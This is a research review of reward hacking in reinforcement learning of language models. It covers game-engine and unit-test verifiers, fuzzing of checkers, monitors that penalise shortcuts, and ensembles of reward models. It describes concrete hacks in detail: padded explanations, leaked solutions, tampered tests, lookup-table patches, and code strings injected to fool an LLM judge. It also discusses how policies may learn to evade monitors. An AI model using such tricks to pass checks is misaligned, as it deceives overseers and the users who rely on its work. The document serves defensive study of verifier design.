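Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Game Development as a Verifiable Trajectory Data Engine*, argue for combining automatic checks with human review when models build game scenes. They compare a game engine, the software that runs a game's physics, graphics and scripts, to the compilers and tests that give a coding model frequent feedback using little compute. A developer may still reject a patch that passes those checks, for instance because it would be hard to maintain. Similarly, the engine can report overlapping objects, unreachable areas and script errors, but it cannot detect whether a scene has the right mood. The engine therefore checks every attempt, and a person decides whether to accept the result.

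Their objective for choosing an output $y$ for a task $x$ is

$$\max_y \; U_H(x,y,h) - \sum_i \lambda_i(h)\,\phi_i\big(C_i(x,y)\big) \quad \text{subject to } G_j(x,y) = 1 \text{ for every } j.$$

$U_H$ is the reviewer's score, typically 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, and $h$ is the context of the review. Each $C_i$ is an engine measurement, such as how deeply two objects overlap. The function $\phi_i$ turns this measurement into a penalty, which is zero when the check detects no fault, and $\lambda_i$ sets its weight. An output must pass every gate $G_j$ to be considered, however much the reviewer likes it.

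An empty room passes the gates and incurs no penalties, but the reviewer rejects it, so it scores 0. A furnished room that the reviewer accepts, with penalties of 0.2, scores 0.8. The engine can only subtract points here, so a clean engine report earns none by itself. The empty room wins only if every acceptable room fails a gate or has penalties above 1.

The reward used in the main experiment is different:

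$$r = \begin{cases} 0.65\,h + 0.35\,e & \text{if all gates pass} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In this formula $h$ is the reviewer's score and $e$ is the engine's, both between 0 and 1. An empty room with a perfect engine score earns 0.35 even when the reviewer rejects it, while a well-furnished room that fails one gate earns nothing. If a group contained seven such furnished rooms and one empty one, GRPO would favour the empty room as strongly as it favoured the room with a single chair. Zhou and colleagues describe human review as a veto, but in this formula only the gates can veto a room. Multiplying the whole reward by $h$ would let the reviewer veto one too.

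They also state a standard guarantee that if the reward used in training never differs from the intended reward by more than $\epsilon$, the best policy under the training reward falls short of the best possible by at most $2\epsilon$. A single hack can make $\epsilon$ large. The empty room earns 0.35 when it should earn 0, so $\epsilon$ is at least 0.35 and the bound on the loss is at least 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1.

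### What the four devices are meant to add

Zhou and colleagues concede that a model can game a loose collision, navigation or budget check if that check is used alone. They call a game engine "a partial verifier, not an oracle" and propose combining verifier ensembles, randomised probes, held-out checks and human review. They give the proposal one sentence and don't describe a design for any of the four, but the purpose of each is fairly clear.

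A *verifier ensemble* combines the verdicts of several verifiers, for example by rejecting whatever any one of them rejects. An ensemble of a collision check and a check for a bed would reject the empty room, but a collision check and a reachability check would both accept it.

A *randomised probe* is a test whose conditions the program draws at random after the output is fixed. Suppose a reachability check always sends a simulated person from the door to the window. A policy can pass by clearing that one path and blocking the rest of the room. If the start and end points vary, the policy has to keep most of the floor clear. Zhou and colleagues describe navigation probes that run with specified agents and random seeds. Fixed seeds make results repeatable, but an optimiser can also tune its output to them.

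The optimiser has no access to a *held-out check* and gets no reward from it, so training does not push outputs towards that check's particular errors. If the reward rises while the held-out score falls, the developer is warned that the model may be gaming the training check. Zhou and colleagues use something close to this when they compare scenes across different game engines. A language model scores the scenes, people inspect every reported score, and none of the scores are used in training.

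Human review covers requirements that nobody has written down. Because it is expensive, the engine filters the candidates first, so reviewers can concentrate on whether a scene serves its purpose instead of looking for overlaps.

The best argument for keeping engine checks in the mixture, despite their gaps, is that people can trace their failures. When a collision check wrongly passes a room, a programmer can find the two objects and the rule that failed to flag them, but a misleading CLIP score can't be traced to a specific rule in this way.

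### The evidence for the combination

Zhou and colleagues found a small but fairly steady benefit from adding human judgement. With 720 training examples, models trained on the combined reward reached a mean generation quality of 0.8197 over eight runs, against 0.7934 for models trained on the engine's reward alone. With 640 examples, the figures were 0.8106 and 0.7904.

They also trained models to predict whether a reviewer had accepted or rejected an edit to a game asset. The test set contained 200 edits, half of them accepted. For each method, they report the best of eight runs, chosen by its score on the same test set. The combined reward was 66.5% accurate, 12 points above the strongest alternative. Choosing the best run this way inflates every method's accuracy. If eight models guessed at random on 200 items, the best would be right about 55% of the time, which is roughly how accurate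 the strongest alternative was. The combined reward did much better than luck would explain, but its usual accuracy is probably below 66.5%.

Zhou and colleagues write that engine checks keep reward hacking measurable, but both of their experiments measure quality and include no hacking rate. Appendix A.1 describes the system's interfaces, training data and reward in detail but doesn't test any of the four devices. Human feedback is the only one the experiments add and remove. The training also reweighted a fixed collection of candidates, which gave the model little opportunity to search for new hacks. Since the system stores both the engine's and the reviewer's verdicts, a direct test would be to count outputs that pass the engine but fail review, with and without the human reward.

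Developers already layer checks in a similar way when they train coding models. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the Beam developers tested each submitted patch in a separate environment, so that a model's changes to its own environment could not reach the verifier. They removed later commits that might reveal the solution, and a second model examined every patch that passed the tests. Any patch it classified as a successful hack received zero reward, a veto that Zhou and colleagues' formula lacks. The developers also looked for nearly identical patches with different grades, because such a pair reveals a grading fault even if nobody knows which grade is right.

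### Tightening the check before training

An automatic check is software, so developers can test it before relying on it. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) argues that developers should stress-test every verifier before using it as a training objective.

The main argument is that a gap in the check takes less work to fix before training than after. A developer who discovers in advance that a collision check passes empty rooms can add a rule and run the check again. If the model starts exploiting the gap before the developer finds it, the problem is harder to notice because the reward is rising. Repairing the check is then not enough, because the model has already learned to produce sparse rooms. The developer may also have to return to an earlier version of the model and repeat the training.

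Such bugs also let through whole families of wrong outputs, so fixing one can remove many hacks. Developers may not have to treat every gap as equally urgent, because it is sometimes possible to predict which ones training will exploit. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* that an audit of the verifier and a short pilot predicted which kind of failure training would produce. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) reports that predictions recorded before training were right about the winning loophole in three runs out of four.

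Supporters of this approach do not want checks to be as strict as possible. Ray argues that a check should accept what the task allows, because excessive strictness rejects valid answers. The developer must therefore know what the task allows, which is easier when the task is adding numbers than when it is designing a bedroom.

### Limiting optimisation or changing the training

Alibaba's Qwen Team doubts that developers can ever finish that work. Its study of rewards for coding models, *The Verification Horizon* (2026), argues that people often cannot state everything they want until a bad result shows them what they left out. A verifier for training should be scalable (practical to run on every attempt), faithful (close to what people want) and robust (reliable under optimisation). Most existing checks have only two of these properties. Unit tests are scalable and fairly robust, but they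 test only a small part of what people want. Language-model judges are scalable and faithful, but a stronger model can learn to exploit them. Expert reviewers are faithful and robust, but there are too few of them. The team concludes that no fixed reward function stays effective as models improve.

The team also cites Rice's theorem, which says that no program can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. This rules out a universal checker, but a good checker could still exist for the programs a model is likely to write for one task, so the practical argument carries more weight.

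Another reason for pessimism is that a policy can collect as many verdicts from the check as the computing budget allows, but information about what people want ultimately has to come from people. Adding a monitor does not remove this imbalance, because the policy then optimises against the check and the monitor together. A monitor trained on past hacks may recognise new ones, but people still have to settle the ambiguous cases.

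*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports a simulation of repeated patching. Over 100 rounds in five environments, models kept finding loopholes, and later outputs often kept an old exploit while appearing to comply with the patch. Many patches addressed the visible wording of a rule but left the exploit's mechanism intact. The failure was partly due to these poor patches, so it is weaker evidence against tighter checks.

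The most direct response to an incomplete check is to optimise less. A *quantiliser* ranks the outputs of a trusted base model by score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, instead of always taking the best. No output can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was before, so

$$P_{\text{new}}(\text{hack}) \le \frac{P_{\text{base}}(\text{hack})}{q}.$$

If one output in 10,000 is a hack and $q$ is 1%, hacks will make up at most 1% of the selected outputs, however highly the verifier scores them. The same limit applies to correct outputs. If the base model solves a task once in 10,000 attempts, the quantiliser will solve it at most 1% of the time. The method therefore suits tasks the base model already performs fairly well, and is of little use for teaching it new ones.

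Other proposals change what training rewards. If a task is impossible because a necessary file is missing, a hack may be the only output that earns any reward. Designers could let the model report the fault instead, and reward the report only if it includes evidence that another program can confirm. Without the evidence requirement, the model could avoid hard tasks by calling them broken.

Developers could also use reinforcement learning only to generate attempts. They would label each attempt as honest or hacked, train a new model to produce attempts that match a given label, and then ask it for honest ones. This removes the direct incentive to maximise the score, but if a hack is mislabelled as honest, the new model is trained to treat it as honest work.

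### Changing the verifier as the model improves

The Qwen Team is also pessimistic about fixed checks, but it proposes to rebuild the verifier whenever the model learns to game it, rather than limit optimisation.

Its main experiment trained a Qwen-Turbo model to fix bugs in real software projects, with unit tests as the reward. The team had removed later commits from the projects' histories and disabled network access for tasks that did not need it, but the model still found shortcuts. In an analysis of attempts on the training tasks, 4.3% involved retrieving material that contained the solution. Of these, 72% passed the tests, compared with 60% of all attempts. Attempts that tampered with the test machinery passed only 41% of the time, but this does not show that tampering lowers the chance of passing, because models may tamper more often when they are already stuck.

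The team then added a monitor that inspects each attempt's commands, file edits and network requests, and cuts the reward when it detects a shortcut. After each training period, a reviewing model examines a sample of attempts, and the team adds recurring new shortcuts to the monitor's list. The results below are averages over three versions of SWE-Bench, a benchmark of bug fixes from real projects. The last row is the sum of the other two.

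| Result | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests and triggered the monitor | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests without triggering it | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The total pass rate fell by almost eight points, while the passes the team counts as clean rose by twenty. The model clearly stopped doing most of what the monitor penalises. It is less certain how much of the rise came from genuine solutions, because the team used the same monitor to train the model and to count the hacks. A model that had switched to shortcuts the monitor doesn't recognise could produce the same results. People could narrow down the answer by reading a random sample of the clean passes.

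The team saw a similar problem with web pages. When a language model judged the source code and screenshots, the trained model wrote longer and longer code, which raised its score. Giving the judge recordings of the page being operated in a browser as well prevented this growth and led to higher test scores.

Rebuilding a verifier can also make it worse. The team revised its instructions for a model that grades whole software projects. Between the first and fourth versions, the share of tasks on which the grader picked the best candidate rose from 57.9% to 67.4%. With a fifth version, which had more detailed rules, it fell to 59.6%. Some of that drop may be due to chance, since the benchmark has only 104 tasks and another measure of ranking hardly changed, but the extra rules had no clear benefit.

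For everyday programming work, the team also changed the training. It trained the policy directly on logged conversations, making responses that users approved of more likely and responses they rejected less likely. It chose not to build a reward model from users' reactions, because a stronger policy would learn to exploit it. The direct training beat ordinary supervised training on all five benchmarks, including 59.8% against 54.2% on SWE-bench Verified. But a language model had labelled the users' reactions, so its labelling errors could still enter the training. Leaving out the reward model also doesn't prevent overoptimisation, as the earlier results on direct alignment algorithms showed.

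### Where the views part

Several of these disagreements depend on facts that experiments can investigate. Tightening a check is worth the money if developers can close most of its loopholes without rejecting much good work. If each repair leaves many other loopholes open, or blocks unusual but correct answers, the money may be better spent elsewhere.

Ensembles depend on their verifiers failing on different outputs. Random probes may not eliminate a hack that fails only some of the draws. For example, a model that fails one test in twenty may lose too little reward for training to remove the hack.

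Developers use the results of held-out checks to choose between models and adjust the training, so information from a hidden test can gradually influence what they build. Human review catches only what people notice in the minutes they have for each output, and they are likely to miss more after training has favoured outputs that look right.

Researchers also disagree about what a model learns when developers block its known hacks. It may learn to do the task, in which case the Qwen Team's cycle of improvement and repair could work for a long time. Or it may learn to hack in ways the monitor does not detect. Each repair would then make the remaining hacks harder to find, strengthening the case for limiting optimisation.

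## Can a check be made tight enough before training?

One way to find loopholes in a check is *fuzzing*, in which testers feed a program many generated inputs to look for bugs. To fuzz a verifier, they generate outputs they know are wrong, such as a furnished bedroom with the bed deleted, and record which ones pass. They can also run a permissive and a strict version of the same check and study the outputs that pass one but not the other. If a check returns a graded score, they can measure how often it gives the worse of two outputs a higher score.

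### Fuzzing a checker

Ray combined the first two methods in a June 2026 study of simple arithmetic, short Python functions and *tool calls*, which are structured messages that a model uses to make another program act, such as by sending an email. For each task, Ray wrote one checker with deliberate but realistic bugs and one strict checker. The buggy arithmetic checker took the first number in the text as the answer. The buggy code checker ran only the visible tests, and also accepted programs that merely printed the expected text. The buggy tool-call checker looked for the required fields but ignored their contents.

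The buggy checkers accepted 83% of the wrong arithmetic answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs, while the strict ones accepted none. Ray then added the strict rules one at a time. Requiring a marked final answer cut the acceptance rate for wrong arithmetic answers from 83% to 23%, and stricter number matching cut it to zero. For tool calls, the largest drop, from 75% to 37%, came from checking the values in the fields. The code checker needed two changes, ignoring printed text and adding hidden tests.

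Even a crude search found these bugs almost at once. Ray drew answers from a fixed pool of templates and found an exploit within two queries in 94 of 100 arithmetic trials and 98 of 100 tool-call trials. A search that kept and mutated high-scoring arithmetic templates reached an average reward of 0.967 with the buggy checker, but only 15.4% of its answers passed the strict checker.

Existing software scored better. The widely used library math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All ten mentioned the right number without marking it as the final answer, so some developers would call this a difference in format rather than a bug. The tool jsonschema accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but only because it could not parse any of them, so a false-positive rate of zero can mean that a check never examined the content.

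The study's main weakness is that Ray wrote the bugs, the mutations and the strict checker. The strict checker's perfect score shows only that it handles the kinds of error the fuzzer generates. A fuzzer for room layouts that only moves furniture, for example, would never produce an empty room. Where the right result is known, a checker can avoid the need to foresee each hack by giving zero reward for any unlisted edit, as Ning and colleagues did. Ray also did not train a language model, so the study shows that the bugs are easy to find but does not measure how much damage they do in training.

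### Measuring which output a check prefers

For graded scores, Arunkumar and colleagues use a measure they call *selection error*. It takes pairs of outputs with different true rewards and gives the probability that the verifier scores the worse one higher, counting a tie as half:

$$s = P\big(V(\text{worse}) > V(\text{better})\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\big(V(\text{worse}) = V(\text{better})\big)$$

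A check that scores every room 0.2 too high has a selection error of 0, and one that gives every room the same score has an error of 0.5. The measure suits GRPO, which scores outputs relative to their group. But computing it requires the true reward, which is usually impossible to measure.

Arunkumar and colleagues built a task in which a program can compute the true reward exactly. Authorisation rules determine whether an AI agent's action is allowed or blocked, based on ten features such as the tool, the user's role and any earlier violations. These features can combine in 124,416 ways, few enough for a program to work through them all. The model must explain a decision in two to four sentences, and its reward depends on whether it cites the features that caused the decision.

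A set of features is a *sufficient reason* if fixing those features guarantees the decision, whatever values the others take. It is minimal if removing any feature would break the guarantee. The score combines precision, the share of cited features that belong to some minimal reason, with recall, the largest share of any one minimal reason that the explanation covers:

$$r = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

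Answers also lose points for being long or for stating the wrong decision. If three features explain a decision and the model cites those three plus five others, recall is 1, precision is 3/8, and the score is about 0.55.

### Training against seven flawed checks

Arunkumar and colleagues then made seven flawed versions of this reward. An *outcome-only* check tests only whether the explanation states the right decision. A *sufficiency* check scores how nearly the cited features guarantee the decision, and a *recall-only* check leaves out precision. A *noisy* check randomly misreads whether features are cited. Of the other three, one cannot distinguish between related features, one works from an outdated rulebook with one rule missing, and one uses a language model to read which features the explanation cites.

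They trained a model with 4 billion parameters for 150 steps against each check, with eight explanations per step, and scored it on 96 unseen cases. Before training, its true reward was 0.731. Where the table gives two results, they come from two runs with different random seeds.

| Training reward | Selection error | Average score | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | correct | 0.838, 0.905 |
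| Sufficiency | 0.209 | too high | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | 0.193 | too high | 0.692 |
| Outcome-only | 0.453 | too high | 0.714 |
| 5% noise | 0.080 | too low | 0.821 |
| 15% noise | 0.192 | too low | 0.678, 0.648 |
| 30% noise | 0.351 | too low | 0.641 |
| Missing rule | 0.066 | too low | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Related features merged | 0.036 | too high | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language-model judge | 0.090 | too low | 0.865 |

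The sufficiency check produced reward hacking. In the first run, its score on the unseen cases ended at 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations with extra features, because citing every feature always guarantees the decision and the check doesn't penalise irrelevant ones. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. Even so, the explanations became shorter, so a monitor that flagged long answers would have missed the padding.

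The outcome-only check failed because it soon stopped providing a training signal. Almost every explanation stated the right decision, so all eight in a group usually scored 1, which left no difference in score for GRPO to reinforce. This happened in 137 of the 150 steps. The check had the worst selection error, but it did less damage than the sufficiency check because training hardly changed the model.

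The model kept updating under noise, but many of the updates pointed in the wrong direction. With ten features and a 15% chance of misreading each, about 80% of explanations contain at least one misreading. These errors cannot raise the score of a perfect explanation but can raise that of a poor one, which narrows the difference in scores that training relies on. Arunkumar and colleagues call this dilution, but the term understates the effect. At 15% and 30% noise, the model ended below its starting point and about as low as under the sufficiency check.

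The harmless checks mostly gave wrong scores but ranked explanations nearly correctly. The language-model judge scored the untrained model too generously, and Arunkumar and colleagues informally expected the model to exploit it. The audit suggested it would not, because the judge's rankings were mostly right, and the model ended level with the exact-reward runs. This was a single run with one judge.

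### What the audit predicted

Arunkumar and colleagues audited most of these checks before training, using texts they had written to be faithful, incomplete, padded, irrelevant or wrong. Checks that scored bad explanations too generously and ranked them badly led to padding, while those that ranked well did little harm. They also needed a short pilot run to see how often all the scores in a group would be equal. One prediction failed, because the check that merges related features caused a loss of 0.065 in one of its two runs, above the limit of 0.05 they had set for a harmless check.

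They also fitted a formula for the damage, meaning how far a run ended below the average of the exact-reward runs:

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta \cdot s \cdot u$$

Here $u$ is the share of steps in which the scores differed within the group. The constant $\beta$ was 1.81 for checks that score too high on average and 0.77 for those that score too low. For the first sufficiency run, the formula gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 = 0.207, and the observed damage was 0.204. For the outcome-only run, it gives 0.071, less than half of the observed 0.158. The fit is also less impressive than a forecast would be, because it uses selection errors from a second audit, done after the runs had finished.

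A repeat of the experiment with different software and eight further configurations showed the same broad pattern. The sufficiency check did damage in all ten new runs, and the damage was clear in seven. But it was smaller, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096 compared with about 0.22 originally, and both values of $\beta$ fell to less than a third of their former size. Changing the number of trained parameters, the numerical precision or the length of training did not explain the difference. With one model, starting from a more capable version turned a negligible effect into a clear one, so a weak model may be unable to exploit a loophole that a better one can. A developer can therefore use the audit as a warning about padding, but cannot yet use it to predict how much harm the padding will do.

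The audit is also limited, like fuzzing, to finding weaknesses that its test texts expose. It flagged the sufficiency check because Arunkumar and colleagues had included padded explanations among those texts. Without the padded explanations, the selection error would probably have been much lower, and the check would have looked safer than it was.

### Leaky tests in ordinary training

The flaws in that experiment were artificial. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied the flaws in MBPP's tests, which people already use to train coding models. MBPP is a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each, and an extended version, MBPP+, has about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. Zhang trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 problems, rewarding it with the original tests in one condition and the additional tests in the other. Each condition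 had five runs of 400 steps. Zhang preregistered the main analysis, including the rule that a loss below 1.5 percentage points would count as acceptable.

Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model, took those that passed the original tests, and measured how many failed the additional tests. This audit predicted where false positives would appear during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On problems the audit flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the additional tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

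However, the leaky tests hardly affected what the model learned. The training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests, but on unseen problems the two conditions ended 0.20 points apart, with an upper bound of 0.75 on the difference. The proportion of false positives did not grow during training, nor did it grow in longer runs of 800 steps with two other models, although one of those experiments was too small to rule out a modest rise.

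One reason is that the additional tests were sometimes wrong. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded false positives and concluded that only 47.6% were definitely wrong. The others included correct programs that a faulty additional test had rejected. Another likely reason is that the wrong programs had little in common. The untrained models already produced the same kinds of mistake, and Zhang found no signs of deliberate tricks. Training has much more to reinforce when a loophole works across many tasks. Padding an explanation works for every authorisation decision, whereas a faulty program that happens to pass three tests is useless for the next problem.

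These results give developers of small models a reason not to put great effort into perfecting every test. They do not establish what a more capable model would do with the same tests over a longer run.

### Attacks by stronger models

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked how many tests a capable model could defeat if it tried. The main sample was 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Rajan gave an attacking model the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the correct fix, and told it to write a patch that passes the tests without solving the problem. A patch counted as an exploit only if it passed the tests and behaved differently from the correct fix on further inputs.

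Claude Sonnet 4 found an exploit for 22.4% of the tasks. With the same prompt, the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one for 57.8%, averaged over three runs. The proportion of hackable tasks therefore depends on both the tests and the attacker, and an audit with last year's model may be of little use for predicting how many tasks next year's model can hack. Both figures are high estimates, because a different patch can still be a valid fix. Counting only differences on inputs mentioned in the bug report lowers the rates to 8.2% and 21.8%. The models were also shown part of the solution, which a policy in training would not see. Without it, Sonnet 5.5 found an exploit for 32.0% of tasks by the broader measure.

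Rajan's first version reported a rate of 28.6%, and other papers still cite a similar figure. Rajan later corrected it because, on three of the 14 tasks counted as hackable, the only passing "exploits" were the correct fix. When Rajan withheld the solution from Sonnet 5.5, 31% of its passing patches were also the correct fix. Asking a model to cheat and counting how often it passes can therefore overstate the number of loopholes.

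The same check found wrong patches in data already used to train one coding model. Of 873 successful attempts in that data, 19.4% behaved differently from the correct fix on an input that the bug report described. Language models reviewed these cases, with no human labelling, and judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes. Other reviews gave figures from 6.4% to 10.5%.

### Repairs that need checking themselves

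A test written to close a loophole can also reject correct solutions. Rajan had a language model write tests to block the exploits and ran each one against the correct fix. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 rejected the correct fix. Adding those tests to the training reward would have replaced false positives with false negatives. A second model judged whether each test would block its exploit. Rajan could check 61 of its favourable verdicts by running the code, and 30 of them were wrong. In one configuration, the judge rated seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired, when only one was.

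Repair worked much better when Rajan accepted a test only if the correct fix passed it and the exploit failed it. This produced valid tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in the training data. The method needs a known correct solution, so it suits bug fixing better than open-ended tasks such as bedroom design.

Tests can remain exploitable even after extensive repair. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then attacked a sample of 100 tasks from the repaired version, giving the model one attempt with the tests visible and one with them hidden, and found exploits for 23. In one exploit, a program that was supposed to rewrite search queries consisted of a table of answers to the 16 tested queries.

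A benchmark of scientific tasks held up better. An agent had an hour to attack each of 61 tasks and did not succeed on any. But when Rajan corrupted correct results, for example by scaling the numbers or replacing them with blanks, 5 of 40 graders accepted clearly wrong output. The earlier attacks had not revealed any of these five faults. Attackers and programs that corrupt correct results search different outputs, so a developer who has tried only one of these methods has little reason to call a check tight.

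### Accuracy on ordinary outputs

An agent can learn to exploit a verifier during training even if the verifier agrees well with human labels, which developers often report as evidence that it is good enough. This happened with *Gaia2*, a benchmark from Meta in which an agent carries out tasks in simulated phone apps. The verifier compares every action that changes something with the actions in a human-written solution. Details such as an email's identifier must match exactly, while a language model judges free text. In one reinforcement-learning experiment, an agent learned to put strings of code into its text, which overwhelmed the language-model judge and led it to accept wrong answers. The developers stopped this exploit by adding a check on the style of the messages, but that would not necessarily stop an agent from switching to another exploit.

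*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) reports that its verifier agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 recorded attempts, compared with 72% for a language-model judge alone. The 98% is for the published version of the verifier, which includes checks against hacking, not the version that the agent had exploited. The attempts came from models running the benchmark, rather than from a policy trained against the verifier. The result is therefore good evidence that the verifier can compare existing models, but much weaker evidence that it would stay accurate during training.

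A more accurate verifier can be easier to hack. Huang and colleagues (2025) found this when they compared checkers for mathematical answers. Fixed rules almost never accept a wrong answer, but they reject many correct ones in unusual formats, which a language model can recognise as correct. But in training, the policy learned to exploit a language-model verifier that the researchers had fine-tuned for the task. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, add that verifiers that write out their judgement were fooled by simple patterns in up to 77.9% of cases, while those that only output a classification were robust.

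Accuracy is an average over a test set, so it can hide a single exploitable error. Suppose one checker rejects 10% of correct answers but never accepts a wrong one. Another is right 99% of the time but accepts any answer containing a certain phrase, which is rare in the test set. The second checker has better accuracy, but it becomes useless once a policy finds the phrase, while the first still rewards only correct answers.

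The outputs also change as the model improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. They suggest that audits on a fixed set of outputs may understate how often a policy finds exploitable errors, but note that nobody has measured this directly during reinforcement learning.

*Avalon-M1* (2026) gives similar evidence from a large training run. The developers audited their training environments beforehand and still merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run. Some of these fixes repaired broken tasks rather than closing loopholes. But in one public environment the project history revealed the correct solution, and in another the feedback included the names of the hidden tests. The developers kept auditing throughout the run, using the model's own attempts, because these show what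 the current policy can find, which a fuzzer written before training can only approximate.

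## Do different verifiers fail on the same outputs?

A developer who cannot close every loophole in one check can add more checks. These help less when they accept the same wrong outputs as the first. Their benefit also depends on how the developer combines the results, because under some rules a high score on one check can offset a failure on another.

### Rules for combining scores

Suppose three checks score rooms from 0 to 1: a collision check, a reachability check, and a language-model judge that is given a picture of the room. An ordinary furnished room with small faults scores 0.7 on all three. A room with a single chair scores 1 on the collision and reachability checks but 0.2 from the judge.

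| Rule | Furnished room | Room with one chair |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Median | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Weighted average (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Average minus half the variance | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Minimum | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Average, with a veto below 0.5 | 0.70 | 0 |

Under the plain average, the optimiser can raise its score by losing 0.5 with the judge and gaining 0.3 on each of the other two checks. Weights change how large the gains must be, but gains on some checks can still make up for a loss on another. A variance penalty reduces the score more the further the checks' scores drift apart, but it has to be large enough to outweigh the gains. If the rule subtracted a tenth of the variance instead of half, the room with one chair would score 0.72 and win.

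The minimum allows no such trade, but it gives no credit for improving any score except the lowest, so one badly calibrated check can determine the whole reward. A veto prevents these trades only when a score falls below its threshold, so a room that scores 1, 1 and 0.5 passes the veto and beats the furnished room by 0.83 to 0.70.

Letting any check veto an output also increases false rejections. If three pass/fail checks each reject 10% of correct outputs, and their errors are independent, together they reject 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% of correct outputs. Ten such checks would reject 65%. With three checks, varied good rooms would earn an average of 0.73, while a hack that reliably passes all three would earn 1. A majority vote of the three would reject only 2.8% of correct outputs, but a hack would need to fool only two of them.

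### Shared blind spots

If three checks each accept 10% of wrong outputs and their errors are independent, all three will accept 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of wrong outputs. But if 2% of wrong outputs pass all three checks for the same reason, the joint rate is at least 2%, even though each check still accepts only 10%. Another 0.05% or so pass all three by coincidence, which makes the total about twenty times the first estimate. Adding more checks that share the same flaw would not bring it below 2%. Measuring each check's accuracy separately cannot reveal this overlap, so a developer has to run all the checks on the same wrong outputs and count how many outputs pass every check.

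These percentages describe a fixed set of outputs, such as samples from the model before training, but training changes what the model produces. Even at 0.1%, a run that samples 8,000 wrong outputs will contain about eight that pass all three checks. The risk then depends mainly on whether the policy can learn to produce more of them. As with a single check, a trick that works on many tasks gives training much more to reinforce than an isolated error does, even if both are equally rare at the start.

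Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on arithmetic tasks in which the damage from a faulty checker depended heavily on the particular error. A model trained with a sound checker solved 85.6% of tasks at the first attempt. The figure was 0.6% when the checker also accepted wrong answers containing the word "python", and 64.3% when it instead accepted wrong answers that opened with "Certainly". The damage increased with the reward that the accepted word earned and with how often the model used it at the start of training.

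### Programs written separately

Software engineers faced the same question with *N-version programming*, proposed in 1978. Several programmers write the same program separately, and a voting program takes the majority answer. This makes software more reliable if the versions fail on different inputs.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They ran a million automated tests on each of 27 versions of one program, which came from two universities and were written from the same specification. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) later reported that each version was extremely reliable by itself, but several failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict. Jack Ganssle,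 an engineer who writes about embedded software, quotes the original paper's conclusion that the data rejected the independence model at the 99% confidence level.

Knight and Leveson limited this conclusion to the program they had studied. Some proponents of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and the two replied in a separate paper. Voting could still help, since correlated versions can outvote some errors. But, at least for this program, multiplying the versions' individual failure rates is not a valid way to estimate how often they fail together.

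Interest in N-version programming has revived because language models can write code cheaply, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). A single model can now write dozens of versions of a checker, but there is less reason to treat them as independent than if 27 people had written them.

### Reward models with different random seeds

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic test of ensembles against overoptimisation in language models. It followed Gao and colleagues' design, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters in place of human judges, but used five proxy reward models instead of one. The five were trained on the same data and differed only in their random seed, which set the scoring layer's starting weights and the order of the training examples. In some experiments, Coste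 and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators.

They compared the average with two more cautious rules for the reward of an answer $a$ to a prompt $q$:

$$R_{\text{min}} = \min_i R_i(q,a), \qquad R_{\text{unc}} = \text{mean}_i\, R_i(q,a) - \lambda\,\text{var}_i\, R_i(q,a).$$

Taking the lowest of the five models' scores prevents a hack if at least one model does not overrate the answer. The second rule penalises answers on which the models disagree.

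Neither cautious rule led to overoptimisation when used to select the best of up to 12,500 answers. With the main 44-million-parameter proxies, the ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% over a single proxy, and by about 75% when the labels were noisy. But the plain average did overoptimise with noisy labels. One proxy that greatly overrates an answer can raise the average even when the other four are right.

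The ensembles failed more often under reinforcement learning. The cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when Coste and colleagues added a small penalty (weight 0.01) for moving away from the original model. A single proxy needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final score. When the policy was trained on the average of the five scores, with noisy labels, the variance between them grew about 2.5-fold, which suggests the policy was finding answers that only some of the proxies overrated. With the variance penalty, the variance grew by about 20%.

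Training with different seeds can expose errors that arise by chance, but not errors that all the models learn from the same data. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied this limit in *Helping or Herding?*, using labels from human annotators. They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each copy five times for each of three tasks, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. They could then compare ensembles whose five members shared a pretrained model with ensembles whose members did not.

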